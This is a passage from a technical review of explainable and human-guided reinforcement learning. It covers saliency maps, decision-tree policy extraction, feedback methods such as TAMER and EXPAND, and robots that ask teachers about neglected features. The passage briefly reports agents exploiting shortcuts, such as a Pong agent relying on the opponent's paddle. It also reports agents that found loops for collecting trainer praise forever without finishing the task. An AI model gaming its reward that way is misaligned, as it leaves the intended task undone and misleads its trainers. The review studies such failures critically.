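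Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims of their own. They used versions of the games in which they could move objects. Moving an object produces a valid game position, whereas blurring produces a picture the game would never show.

- In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, a map lights up around a gap in the wall. A popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at such tunnels. The researchers moved the tunnel sideways, and the bright region didn't reliably move with it. The brightness seems to have depended on the place.
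- In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score is often as bright as the agent's own figure, which suggests that the agent uses the score as a guide. The researchers froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. The agent did worse in every case, and by differing amounts, yet the maps hardly changed.
- Also in Amidar, enemies seem to light up when they come close. Measured over 1,000 frames, distance and brightness had next to no relation, and moving the enemies nearer or further away made almost no difference. The researchers had seen a pattern that wasn't there.

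In Amidar, the score did affect the agent, as the map suggested, which is a reason not to dismiss the maps altogether. But the map didn't show how the score affected the agent or which changes would do the most damage.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring but bad for explaining. They recommend stating each claim in a form that an experiment could refute, by specifying which objects the map highlights, what the agent has therefore learned, and how it will therefore behave. The researcher then changes the game and checks whether the agent behaves as predicted. Delfosse and colleagues tested a claim in the same way when they made the opponent invisible, but they got their claim from a decision tree instead of a saliency map.

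Saliency maps can also lead to a good claim. When Greydanus and colleagues watched their own Pong agent, which won over 95% of its games, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen before shooting at the top. The saliency maps showed that, as the ball approached, the agent attended to little besides its own paddle, and hardly to the ball. They inferred that it had memorised a sequence of moves that worked against this particular opponent. So developers had reason to distrust Pong agents years before the tree, though Delfosse and colleagues call the fault "previously unknown". But the earlier maps didn't provide a rule stated in terms of the two paddles and the distance between them, and that rule made the later test and repair so easy to design.

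### Turning a network into a tree

SCoBots get their trees from VIPER. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced this method for a different purpose, to produce policies simple enough for a computer to prove things about, such as that a controller never drops the ball. The researchers' checking program found a starting position from which their tree would lose a simplified Pong, and they fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer.

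The obvious way to copy a network is to record its games and fit a tree to them. But the tree will make mistakes, and these lead it into positions that the network never reached and the tree therefore never saw. VIPER deals with this by letting the tree play:

1. The network plays some games. The program records each state with the network's action and fits a first tree.
2. The tree plays. For every state it gets into, the program asks the network what it would have done.
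3. The program adds these answers to the collection, draws a new sample from it that favours important states, and fits a new tree.
4. After repeating this many times, the program keeps the tree that performs best.

A state is important if a wrong move there loses a lot of future reward. VIPER measures this as the value of the state under the network's policy minus the Q-value of the worst action. For the delivery robot at the fork, that is 4 − 1 = 3. On a straight path, where little can go wrong, it is close to 0, so VIPER trains the tree on the fork far more often. With these values, VIPER produced trees about a tenth the size of those from DAGGER, an older method that uses only the network's actions.

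These trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and played Pong perfectly, given object positions instead of pixels. Although that is small for a proof, it is a lot for a person to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a person can always list the rules behind one move of a VIPER tree, but can't work through a deep tree to predict its moves. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are also larger than necessary for the score they reach.

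Decision trees are nevertheless the most common form of readable policy copy. Of the 34 works in Saulières's survey that fit such a copy, 17 use a tree and five use a program. A tree is in effect a program made of if-statements, but a program can also calculate. "If the ball is higher than the paddle, move up" takes one line of code. A tree that can compare only one number at a time with a fixed threshold has to approximate that rule with a series of splits, such as whether the ball is above 100, whether the paddle is below 100, and whether the ball is above 110.

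Supplying the difference between the two heights as an input removes the staircase, which is why SCoBots include relations. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees got worse in six of the nine games. Agents that kept the small network instead of a tree got noticeably worse in only one game, because a network can compute the differences itself.

### What a smaller tree loses

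A tree with fewer leaves has to treat more situations alike, so at some point it will depart from the network. Bastani and colleagues prove exactly what this costs:

points lost per game = number of steps × average value lost per step

The value lost per step is the value the network predicts for its own action minus the value it predicts for the tree's action, averaged over the states the tree visits. A tree that loses 0.01 points per step is 10 points behind after 1,000 steps.

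Fidelity, measured as the share of states in which the tree and the network choose the same action, is a poor guide to the score, because most disagreements have no effect on the score while a few can reduce it to nothing. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which a policy that disagrees with the network in only a tiny share of steps gets no reward, while another that disagrees much more often gets almost the full reward.

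The same thing happens in practice. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) copied networks into decision trees and into linear and logistic regression formulas. In a game about landing a spacecraft, one tree agreed with its network in 78% of states and the logistic formula in 73%, but the tree earned 46% of the network's return and the formula earned 198%. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. That makes sense if the copy will replace the network. A developer looking for the network's faults needs fidelity more than return, because a copy that earns twice the return is evidently not making the same mistakes.

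ReShap fits a tree to copy an agent that plays from raw pixels. The tree's inputs are the 16 numbers to which the network's first layers compress the picture. ReShap also computes a Shapley value for each number, which is its average contribution to the decision over all combinations of the others. Unlike VIPER, it fits the tree only once, using games played by the network alone. In Ms. Pac-Man, this was enough for the trees to match the return of two networks almost exactly. A tree also matched a third network, but that network pressed the same button throughout. With the spacecraft, the trees achieved between 46% and 82% of the networks' return.

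Qian and colleagues measured these scores on the full trees but cut the printed ones to a depth of three for legibility. A developer who studies a printed tree therefore sees a simplified version of the tree that copies the agent.

### Following a tree and understanding it

Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out by hand which action a Ms. Pac-Man tree would take in each of four game states. Hector Kohler and colleagues had proposed this test in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025). Qian's team recorded the participants' answers and response times and asked them to rate their trust from 1 to 5.

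The study is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the method preserves "human comprehension and trust", because it covered only one game and one tree and tested no other form of explanation. The questions also don't seem to fit the printed tree, and may come from an earlier version. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, nearly all in the hundreds or thousands, but the tree's first split is on whether feature 13 is above 0.81, and the features in the worked examples stay below 20.

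The larger problem is that a correct answer would not prove that someone understood the agent. Anyone who can compare two numbers can follow the path "feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97, feature 11 is at most 20.08, so take action 7" without learning anything about Ms. Pac-Man. The features have no names because the network learned them during training. Qian and colleagues had a language model turn the path into prose, and it produced a fluent paragraph about feature 13 exceeding its threshold. With a Pong tree of this kind, Delfosse and colleagues could have traced every decision without noticing that one of the features represented the opponent.

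With the spacecraft, the inputs are physical quantities, and the same method produces a tree whose rules a developer can check. One rule is to fire the main engine if the craft is falling fast and not rotating much.

### Do readable policies need ready-made concepts?

This difference leads to the main objection to readable policies, which is that they seem to work only where somebody has already supplied a short list of meaningful inputs, while most real tasks begin with a camera image. The Pong case is open to this objection because its SCoBots got the paddles' positions from the game's memory, through a tool that makes almost no errors, instead of from the screen. Bastani and colleagues also used positions instead of pixels as the inputs to their Pong tree.

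There are several replies to this objection. Bastani and colleagues consider meaningful inputs a reasonable requirement for safety-critical systems, and point out that most proofs need a model of the environment in those terms anyway. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a worse extractor by hiding 5% of objects and randomly shifting the rest by a few pixels. Agents learned about as well as before in every game but one, though the test used the small network, and a tree with hard thresholds might perform less well. Some extractors learn to find objects in the picture, but replacing the memory reader with one of these after training lowers the scores.

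Better extractors won't help if objects are the wrong concepts for describing the task. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where a list of ghosts and pellets leaves out the maze. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) raises the more general questions of what should count as a concept for an agent and how to handle concepts that depend on each other. It adds that researchers promise a great deal for concept bottlenecks but rarely test whether people find them readable. Qian and colleagues hope that models trained on both images and text will one day name the features. If those names are a model's guesses, developers will have to test them in the same way as claims based on a saliency map.

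A bottleneck makes shortcuts easier to remove, however well people read it. The agent receives only what is on the list, so a developer can rule out a shortcut by deleting a line, as with the enemy's paddle. With a deep network, the developer would have to change the game or the reward, retrain the agent, and then test whether the shortcut was gone.

Many development teams may find it practical to train a readable agent alongside the one they intend to use. The SCoBot's tree exposed a shortcut available to any agent playing the game. The tree didn't explain the deep network, but one experiment showed that the network had taken the same shortcut. Training a second agent is slower than looking at a heatmap, but a specialist in development usually has the time, unlike a teammate who has to read a tree in the middle of a game.

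## Training: people who explain their feedback to the agent

In the training phase, the person watching the agent often has no technical knowledge and can change its behaviour only through feedback, which in the simplest systems means pressing a button for "good" or "bad". Trainers usually can't edit the agent's inputs, as Delfosse and colleagues did when they removed the opponent's paddle to stop their Pong agent relying on it. Several research groups have therefore let trainers explain their feedback to the agent by highlighting parts of an image, giving counterfactuals or writing text. Retzlaff and colleagues recommend these same forms for explaining the agent to the trainer.

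### Learning to predict the trainer's approval

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, showed how people can train an agent with nothing but good and bad signals. The agent never receives the task's own reward. Instead, it learns to predict the trainer's signal for each action in each state, and it repeats these steps:

1. It checks whether the trainer has given a signal since the last action. If not, it learns nothing, because a silent trainer may be satisfied, distracted or gone.
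2. If there is a signal, it compares the signal with its prediction and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the error.
3. It predicts the signal for every action now available and takes the one with the highest prediction.

Suppose the delivery robot predicts 0.4 for turning left at the fork and 0.1 for turning right. It turns left, and the trainer presses minus, which counts as −1. At a learning rate of 0.25, the prediction for left falls to 0.4 + 0.25 × (−1 − 0.4) = 0.05. This is below the 0.1 for right, so the robot turns right next time.

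Unlike the Q-learning formula, this one contains no future rewards. Knox and Stone assume that trainers already take the consequences into account, so a trainer who sees the robot heading for the puddle presses minus before it gets stuck. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found some support for this in an experiment where 791 people recruited online trained a cartoon dog to walk home across four tiles. A perfect teacher who knew the dog's learning rule could train any of the dogs in about 11 steps. People did relatively well with dogs that gave little weight to future rewards and adjusted quickly, though they still took longer than that. The paper also cites earlier work in which agents that planned for future rewards found loops where they could collect praise forever without finishing the task.

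In fast tasks, it is harder to match feedback to the right action. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain momentum, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds. The program spreads each signal over the roughly three actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) tested TAMER with nine human trainers on Tetris and nineteen on Mountain Car. For each task, at least a quarter of the trainers couldn't program. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers had agents clearing about 66 lines per game by the third game. One agent that learned from the game's own score peaked at 50 lines after 120 games. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines but needed thousands of games. In Mountain Car, the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as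 well as the other fifteen, so laypeople can train agents this way.

### What a minus sign leaves open

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that a trainer's button press may refer to one state or to a whole sequence. Even if it's clear which action the trainer meant, the button press doesn't show what was wrong with it.

Suppose the robot turns left when it is dark, the courtyard is wet, the parcel is heavy and the battery is low, and the trainer presses minus. For simplicity, suppose the agent knows that the trainer considers turning left bad when some particular set of these conditions all hold, and fine otherwise. Each of the four conditions may or may not be part of the rule, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, including one under which turning left is always bad. There are also 16 possible situations, since each condition may or may not hold.

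| Feedback | Rules still possible | Situations in which the agent can judge a left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Minus | 16 | 1 |
| Minus, with only the wet ground marked as relevant | 2 | 8 |
| Minus, and "left would have been fine if it were dry" | 8 | 9 |
| Minus, and "because the courtyard is wet, and for no other reason" | 1 | 16 |

The minus alone doesn't eliminate any of the possible rules. To convey the full rule with the buttons, the trainer would need at least four more presses in well-chosen situations, because each press can at best halve the number of possible rules. A real agent doesn't keep a list of possible rules. A neural network applies the effect of a minus to whatever situations it represents as similar, which might be other wet courtyards or other dark evenings.

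### Marking what mattered in the picture

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents EXPAND, a method in which the trainer gives good-or-bad feedback and draws boxes around the relevant objects. The agent also learns from the task's ordinary reward, using Q-learning.

The trainer's good or bad signal acts directly on the Q-values. If the trainer marks an action as good, the agent's penalty is the gap between that action's value and the highest value. If the trainer marks the agent's highest-valued action as bad, the penalty is the gap between that action's value and a point 0.05 below the next best value. For example, if a robot's Q-values are 7 for left and 4 for right, marking left as bad gives a penalty of 7 − (4 − 0.05) = 3.05, and training lowers the value of left until it falls below the value of right.

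EXPAND then makes five copies of the picture, blurring everything outside the boxes to a different degree in each. It gives the copies the same good or bad label as the original and adds a penalty if the agent's Q-values for a copy differ from those for the original. Greydanus and colleagues used blurring to test whether an agent relied on part of a picture, whereas EXPAND uses it to train the agent not to rely on what is outside the boxes.

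Guan and colleagues tested this on a small taxi game and four Atari games, mostly with simulated trainers. An agent that had already learned the game gave the good and bad signals, and hand-written rules drew the boxes. In the taxi game and Pong, EXPAND learned to play almost perfectly with 35% less experience and feedback than agents that received only good and bad signals. In Enduro, a racing game, it took 80,000 steps to reach a score that an older method reached in 120,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, the boxes made no difference.

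Blurring or cropping pictures without regard to the boxes didn't help and sometimes did harm, so the improvement didn't come simply from having more pictures. How the agent uses the boxes also matters. Guan and colleagues tried penalising an agent whenever its saliency map differed from the trainer's boxes, and it failed to learn any of the five tasks.

In Pong, the simulated trainer marked the ball and both paddles, so the opponent's paddle stayed sharp in every copy. The agent could still have learned the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues found, because boxes remove only the distractions that a trainer recognises.

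Three graduate students also trained agents on Enduro for up to 30 minutes per agent. Software drew boxes around the cars and lanes, so the students only had to deselect irrelevant objects or correct mistakes. They gave an average of 2,026 pieces of feedback with boxes and 2,405 without, so the boxes slowed them slightly, but the agents learned clearly better. However, graduate students aren't typical lay trainers, and the software did much of the marking. The totals also come to more than one piece of feedback per second, probably because a single press applied to nearly two seconds of play, and they don't show how many boxes the students had to adjust.

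### Adding what would have been right

In *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021), a trainer who gives negative feedback can add one of two kinds of counterfactual. A counterfactual action names something the agent could have done instead, such as "turning right here would have been good". A counterfactual state describes when the agent's action would have been right, such as "turning left would have been good if the courtyard had been dry".

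The agent then learns from two cases, the one that happened (−1) and the alternative (+1):

error = (−1 − prediction for the real case)² + (1 − prediction for the alternative)² + max(0, cosine of the angle between the two cases)

The last term uses cosine similarity to compare the lists of numbers the network uses to represent the two cases. If the lists for the wet fork and the dry fork are almost identical, the cosine is close to 1, and training pushes the two representations apart. The network thus learns to tell wet from dry, which it must do before it can treat them differently.

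The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and finding a goal on a grid. All the trainers were simulated, again by agents that had mastered the task. Karalus and Lindner measured how far each learner fell short of perfect performance over all of training. Agents learned faster with counterfactual actions than with plain TAMER, especially early on, when they made many mistakes for the trainer to correct. Extra examples that were correct but unrelated to the mistake helped less. They don't give the improvement over TAMER as a percentage.

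Counterfactual states worked less well than counterfactual actions and performed poorly in some tasks. When the researchers made part of the feedback random, counterfactual actions still helped, but counterfactual states had difficulty matching plain TAMER. Karalus and Lindner suggest that an agent can use a better action the next time it reaches the same state, but may not know how to reach the state in a counterfactual.

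The more successful kind of counterfactual explains less. "Turning right would have been good" corrects the agent without giving a reason. A counterfactual state can give a reason, but only if it differs from the real state in just the respect that matters, and the method doesn't require that. If the alternative is a dry courtyard in daylight with a light parcel, it doesn't single out the puddle. The experiment is therefore better evidence for corrections than for explanations. It also doesn't show how a person would describe an alternative state, though Karalus and Lindner suggest speech or dragging objects around on a screen.

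### Reasons in words

Language is the obvious way for people to give reasons, and models can now process it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys agents that improve through natural-language feedback from people, other programs or themselves. *M3HF* (2025) uses a language model to turn human comments of mixed quality into reward functions for several agents that must coordinate.

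Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a reason to a comparison between two clips. In their example, a robot arm should pick up a box large enough for toys. If the large box is always red and the small one always blue, the reward model may learn colour instead of size, like the model that rewarded sunshine instead of considerate driving. Adding the reason "because the box is larger" would identify size as the feature to use.

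ReCouPLe turns the clip, the task description and the reason into vectors (lists of numbers). It splits the clip's vector into one part in the direction of the reason and one at right angles to it, and scores both against the task description. Suppose that size contributes 3 points and colour 2 in the clip with the large red box, while size contributes 1 and colour 0 in the other clip. The clip with the large box then scores 2 points higher on each feature. ReCouPLe trains the size score to predict the preference. Its stricter version also penalises the squared difference between the clips in the rest of the score, here 2² = 4, until colour no longer helps to explain the choice.

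Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on two simulated tasks, picking up and placing the larger of two cubes, and then swapped the colours. For picking up, a model trained without reasons chose the right clip 60% of the time, and ReCouPLe did so 82% of the time. A simpler method, which only trained the model to score clips on the stated reason as an extra task, reached 62%. As with EXPAND, the benefit depended on how the method used the reason.

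A program, not a person, generated all of these preferences and reasons. For the cubes, the reason was always a version of "the cube is larger", which was always true.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people compared 350 pairs of clips of a simulated off-road robot. For each pair, they picked the better clip and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. The researchers also tried regularization, a mathematical penalty that keeps the learned rewards small, stops them from jumping between steps and requires nothing from the trainer. They gave the learned reward a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 relative to the task's own reward. Three people judged the resulting behaviour without knowing which version produced it.

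| Reward model trained with | Success, weight 0.1 | Judges' preference, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Judges' preference, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and regularization | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to choices improved the results in every column, but adding regularization improved them more. Adding reasons to regularization raised the success rate at one weight and lowered it at the other. It also made the robot keep slightly further from obstacles at both weights, which fits the "safe clearance" tag. Results from one task and three judges are weak evidence, but a team with little annotator time should probably try regularization before asking people for reasons.

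### Effort and wrong reasons

According to *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a single overall judgement is easy to give but hides specific errors, while detailed feedback is more precise but can take more effort. The effort adds up quickly if people have to teach each feature separately. In a user study for *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), the largest sets contained 100 answers for each of just two features, a robot's distance from a person and its distance from a stove.

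The program can reduce the effort by constructing the counterfactuals itself. In *CRED* (2026), people only choose between alternatives that the program designed to be informative. Participants reported a lower mental workload than with two other ways of selecting comparisons (a median of 1.83, against 2.33 and 2.67). Karalus and Lindner couldn't measure the mental effort their counterfactuals require because they used simulated trainers.

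Wrong reasons from trainers are a more serious problem. Knox and Stone preferred buttons to advice partly because trainers often know that an agent did badly without knowing why. If they have to give a reason anyway, they may guess. If the trainer at the fork blames the darkness when the real problem was the puddle, the robot may learn that wet courtyards are fine in daylight, whereas a negative rating alone would have left both causes possible.

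With some methods, leaving something out can also mislead the agent. EXPAND trains the agent to ignore everything outside the boxes, so a trainer who marks the puddle but overlooks an approaching cyclist teaches the robot to disregard cyclists. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) similarly assumes that the features people mention when describing their preferences are the ones that matter, and creates extra training examples by swapping the others. This works well if people mention everything relevant, but they may leave out whatever seems too obvious to say.

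A correct reason can still be incomplete if it identifies a feature but not how much that feature should count. In a study for *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), where the robot told people which feature it was unsure about, one participant didn't know "how much to prioritize" that feature over the others.

Most of these problems don't show up in experiments with simulated trainers. In one experiment by Hwang and colleagues, the simulated trainer chose each reason at random, with higher odds for the features that contributed most to the preference. People don't have such direct access to the causes of their own choices.

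Trainers don't have to explain everything, though. In Karalus and Lindner's method, the counterfactual is optional, so a trainer who can't say what was wrong can give only negative feedback. Hwang and colleagues found that ReCouPLe still chose the right clip 78% of the time in the colour-swapped picking task when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. An interface could therefore ask for reasons only when the trainer feels sure of them, but nobody has tested whether those reasons are correct.

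## Training: a robot arm that tells its teacher what it is unsure about

Before explaining a mistake, a trainer has to work out what the agent misunderstood, and a wrong guess can make matters worse. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot work this out instead. In their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, a person guides a robot arm through a task by hand several times. The robot looks for an aspect of the task that the person seems to have neglected, names it, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it.

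In the training phase, the person is a teacher who can demonstrate the task but can't edit the reward. Retzlaff and colleagues recommend two-way explanation for this phase, and here the robot says what it is unsure about and the teacher responds with a demonstration. They also recommend short text, which the robot uses, though to describe what it doesn't know rather than why it acted as it did.

### Neglect or indifference

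Suppose the arm is learning to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The teacher always keeps the cup upright but moves it past a laptop sometimes at 10 centimetres and sometimes at 50. The usual methods infer that the distance to the laptop doesn't matter. That may be right, but the teacher may also have been too busy with the cup to think about the laptop.

To express this difference, Merker and colleagues start from a linear reward. They describe a path by its features, such as how upright the cup stays (φ₁) and how far the arm keeps from the laptop (φ₂), and multiply each by a weight θ for how much the teacher cares about it:

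reward = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

Teachers don't always demonstrate the best path, so the method assumes only that they choose better paths more often. It also gives each feature an attention weight β, for how reliably the teacher attended to it:

probability of a path ∝ e^(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

The two weights appear only as a product, so if the teacher ignores the laptop (β₂ = 0), the demonstrations look the same whatever the value of θ₂. More demonstrations of the same kind won't help. The robot has to get the teacher to attend to the laptop.

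### How the robot finds the neglected feature

People who care about a feature and attend to it tend to produce similar values each time, so a wide spread suggests neglect. The robot uses this in three steps:

1. It computes how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. It compares that variance with what simulated teachers produce when they attend to the feature and when they ignore it. This is necessary because a spread that is large for a tilt angle may be small for a distance.
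3. It considers every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable one.

Take the two features above, and suppose that the small spread in uprightness is nine times as likely if the teacher attended to it as if not. Suppose also that the wide spread in laptop distance is four times as likely if the teacher neglected it. If all four possibilities were equally probable beforehand, the robot gets:

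| Neglected | Uprightness | Laptop distance | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 1 | 9 | 18% |
| Laptop distance | 9 | 4 | 36 | 72% |
| Uprightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| Both | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8% |

So the robot asks about the laptop. In a cluttered scene, a language model first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task, such as the distance to a fork. Otherwise the robot would ask about every feature the teacher had good reason to ignore.

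Both parts can miss questions the robot should ask. A teacher who has an unusual wish, and does want the arm to stay away from the fork, will never be asked about it. And a feature may vary little only because the situation didn't allow it to vary more. Merker and colleagues mention obstacles at the edge of the workspace as a reason demonstrations may lack information. But a distance that hardly changes looks much like one the teacher controlled carefully, so the robot probably wouldn't ask about it.

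### Learning from two kinds of demonstration

After the request, the robot has old demonstrations that are informative about uprightness and new ones about the laptop. It gives each set different attention weights, β. For the old set, β is low for the neglected feature (the laptop) and high for the rest. For the new set, β is high for the laptop and low for the rest. The robot then looks for the single set of θ values that makes all the demonstrations most probable.

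Suppose, to simplify, that the cup is either upright or tilted, the path is either far from the laptop or near it, and the teacher cares equally about both. With yes-or-no features, the best-fitting weight for each is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the feature is present to how often it is absent.

| | Cup upright | Far from laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 20 old demonstrations | 18 | 10 |
| 10 new demonstrations | 5 | 9 |
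| θ if the robot pools all 30 | ln(23/7) = 1.2 | ln(19/11) = 0.5 |
| θ with attention weights of 1 and 0 | ln(18/2) = 2.2 | ln(9/1) = 2.2 |

Pooling makes uprightness seem more than twice as important as distance, because the teacher relaxed about the cup while concentrating on the laptop. With attention weights, the robot learns that the two matter equally. If only 5 of the 10 new paths had stayed far from the laptop, θ for distance would have been ln(5/5) = 0, and the robot could have concluded that the teacher really was indifferent to distance.

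With simulated teachers, who gave ten demonstrations and then up to five more, the method generally recovered the reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features did. On a small grid with two features, the distances to a goal and to an obstacle, it did as well as a version given the neglected feature from the start. The robot still scored well when the simulated teacher neglected the arm's height above the table, apparently because paths that were good in the other respects also tended to stay low.

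### A study with twelve teachers

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real Franka arm to carry a mug. Before each condition, the researchers reminded them of four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from electronics and from people. Every participant taught the robot in three conditions, in varying order:

- With no guidance, the robot only asked them to show it how to move the mug.
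- In the second condition, the robot first carried out the movement it currently thought best.
- In the third, it named a feature, for example by saying that it was uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop.

In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for a robot that had learned too little about people and three for one that had learned too little about the laptop. The researchers added these to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations, trained a new reward and measured how good its favoured paths really were. On their scale, a difference of 1 is the full gap between the worst path and the best.

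| | No guidance | Watching the robot act | Named feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Time per demonstration | 17.3 s | 14.6 s | 16.6 s |
| Participants who liked it best | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The named feature did significantly better than both alternatives, but the improvement was only 0.021, about 2% of the range. In the other two conditions, extra demonstrations made the robot slightly worse.

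The differences in workload and time weren't significant, which makes sense because participants moved the same arm along similar routes in every condition. Participants didn't clearly prefer any condition either. Some of those who liked watching the robot act said it gave them a concrete movement to correct. One participant who preferred no guidance said that knowing what confused the robot meant having to "think a bit more" about how to convey the correction. But participants who had only watched the robot often misjudged which feature it had failed to learn, so here too, people could like a form of explanation without getting the right information from it.

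### How much of the gain came from the explanation

The three conditions differed both in what the robot told people and in how it used their demonstrations. The robot used the separate attention weights only after it had named a feature, and pooled all demonstrations in the other conditions. Merker and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis twice, once with the weighting on for every condition and once with it off.

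With the weighting off, the demonstrations that people gave after hearing the named feature changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. With the weighting on, the three conditions no longer differed significantly, although the named feature still came out ahead. So the explanation produced no gain without the weighting, and the weighting seems to have delivered much of its benefit without the explanation. (With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.)

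Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only after an explanation, because otherwise the robot has no information about what the teacher was attending to. This is true of the new demonstrations, but the robot assesses the old ones by their spread, so it could discount what they imply about the laptop without explaining anything to the teacher. The study had no condition that changed only the weights of the old demonstrations, which would have been the fairest comparison for the explanation.

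The explanation changed how people taught. When the robot named the distance to people, participants' average distances from the laptop varied more than three times as much as without guidance. Other unnamed features also varied more. This probably explains why the weighting mattered so much. Teachers who concentrate on one goal are less careful about the others, and a robot that pools all the data treats this as evidence that the others don't matter.

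The explanation hardly changed the average score for the feature it named. The score for distance from people was 0.418 after the explanation and 0.412 without guidance, and for the laptop the scores were 0.380 and 0.378. Some participants took the explanation to mean that the robot wanted to see a safe working distance and went closer, while others kept as far away as they could. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

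The study also didn't test the hardest part of the method, finding the right feature, because the researchers supplied it. The robot's explanation was therefore always correct. A wrong explanation could lead the teacher to concentrate on something the robot already knew, and the weighting could make the robot discount good demonstrations. Since every participant knew that all four goals mattered, the study also couldn't show whether the robot can distinguish a goal the teacher neglected from one the teacher doesn't care about, which was the reason for asking the teacher.

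### Asking for comparisons instead

If the teacher neglected the laptop because the arm was hard to guide, another demonstration would pose the same difficulty. In the sequel, *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same three researchers reduce the teacher's effort by having the robot show two movements and ask which is better.

Robots that learn this way usually start from what the demonstrations suggest, and then choose the question whose answer should reduce their uncertainty the most. The trouble is that a robot can be confidently wrong about a neglected feature, in which case it wastes its first questions on correcting itself. The researchers avoid this by editing the robot's beliefs about the weights before it asks anything. With made-up numbers for the coffee cup:

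| Feature | Belief after the demonstrations | Edited belief |
|---|---|---|
| Uprightness, which the teacher demonstrated well | About 0.7 | Unchanged |
| Distance to the laptop, which the teacher neglected | About −0.1 | Every value equally plausible |
| Distance to an apple, which is irrelevant | About 0.2, by coincidence | Close to 0 |

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is now about the laptop, so the usual rule picks questions about it. The robot can also explain itself by naming the laptop and asking the person to focus on it. It then interprets the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, including only the named feature in the scores, as if the person had ignored everything else.

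In simulation, the edited beliefs improved the reward over the usual method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain across 20 settings was 30.8%, after four questions, when the simulated teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a sharp utensil pointed at them. None of these gains came from explanations, which the researchers tested separately.

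The user study again had 12 participants. Each tried four versions, which asked either ordinary questions or informed ones (based on the edited beliefs), with or without an explanation. For each version, participants answered ten questions in each of two tasks and watched the movements in a simulator. A program, not the participants, had produced a flawed set of demonstrations beforehand, and the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis of what was missing.

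| | Ordinary questions | Ordinary, with explanation | Informed questions | Informed, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, out of 100 | 24.7 | 17.6 | 25.1 | 17.2 |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 3.00 | 2.08 |

Informed questions and explanations each improved the learned reward by about the same amount, and combining them improved it more than their separate gains would predict. The effects were very large. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the otherwise unexplained variation a factor accounts for, was 0.92 for the questions and 0.87 for the explanations. This is probably partly because all participants started from the same set of simulated demonstrations, which removed a major source of variation. Because the study used only one set, it is unknown how well the result would hold for other flawed demonstrations.

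Explanations also lowered participants' workload, made the questions easier to answer, and made their purpose easier to understand. But participants didn't feel significantly better able to teach the robot what it needed, and their rankings of the four versions didn't differ significantly.

This is better evidence than the first study for naming the feature, but the learning again changed along with the explanation. When the robot names a feature, it also interprets the answers differently and may choose different questions. The researchers report no comparison that separates these effects, as they did the first time.

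The simulations were less favourable to explanations. With ordinary questions, a simulated person who followed a correct explanation taught the robot less than one who received no explanation. Answers about the laptop alone don't show the robot how to balance it against keeping the cup upright. The method also limits the sum of the squared weights to 1, so if the laptop's weight grows to 0.9, the weight for keeping the cup upright can't exceed √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44, however well the teacher demonstrated it. The simulated person considers every feature unless told otherwise, so an explanation can only take information away. Real people probably lose track of some features when they compare two movements, so they may gain more from the advice than they lose. The researchers suggest widening the focus again as the robot learns, but haven't tested when to do so.

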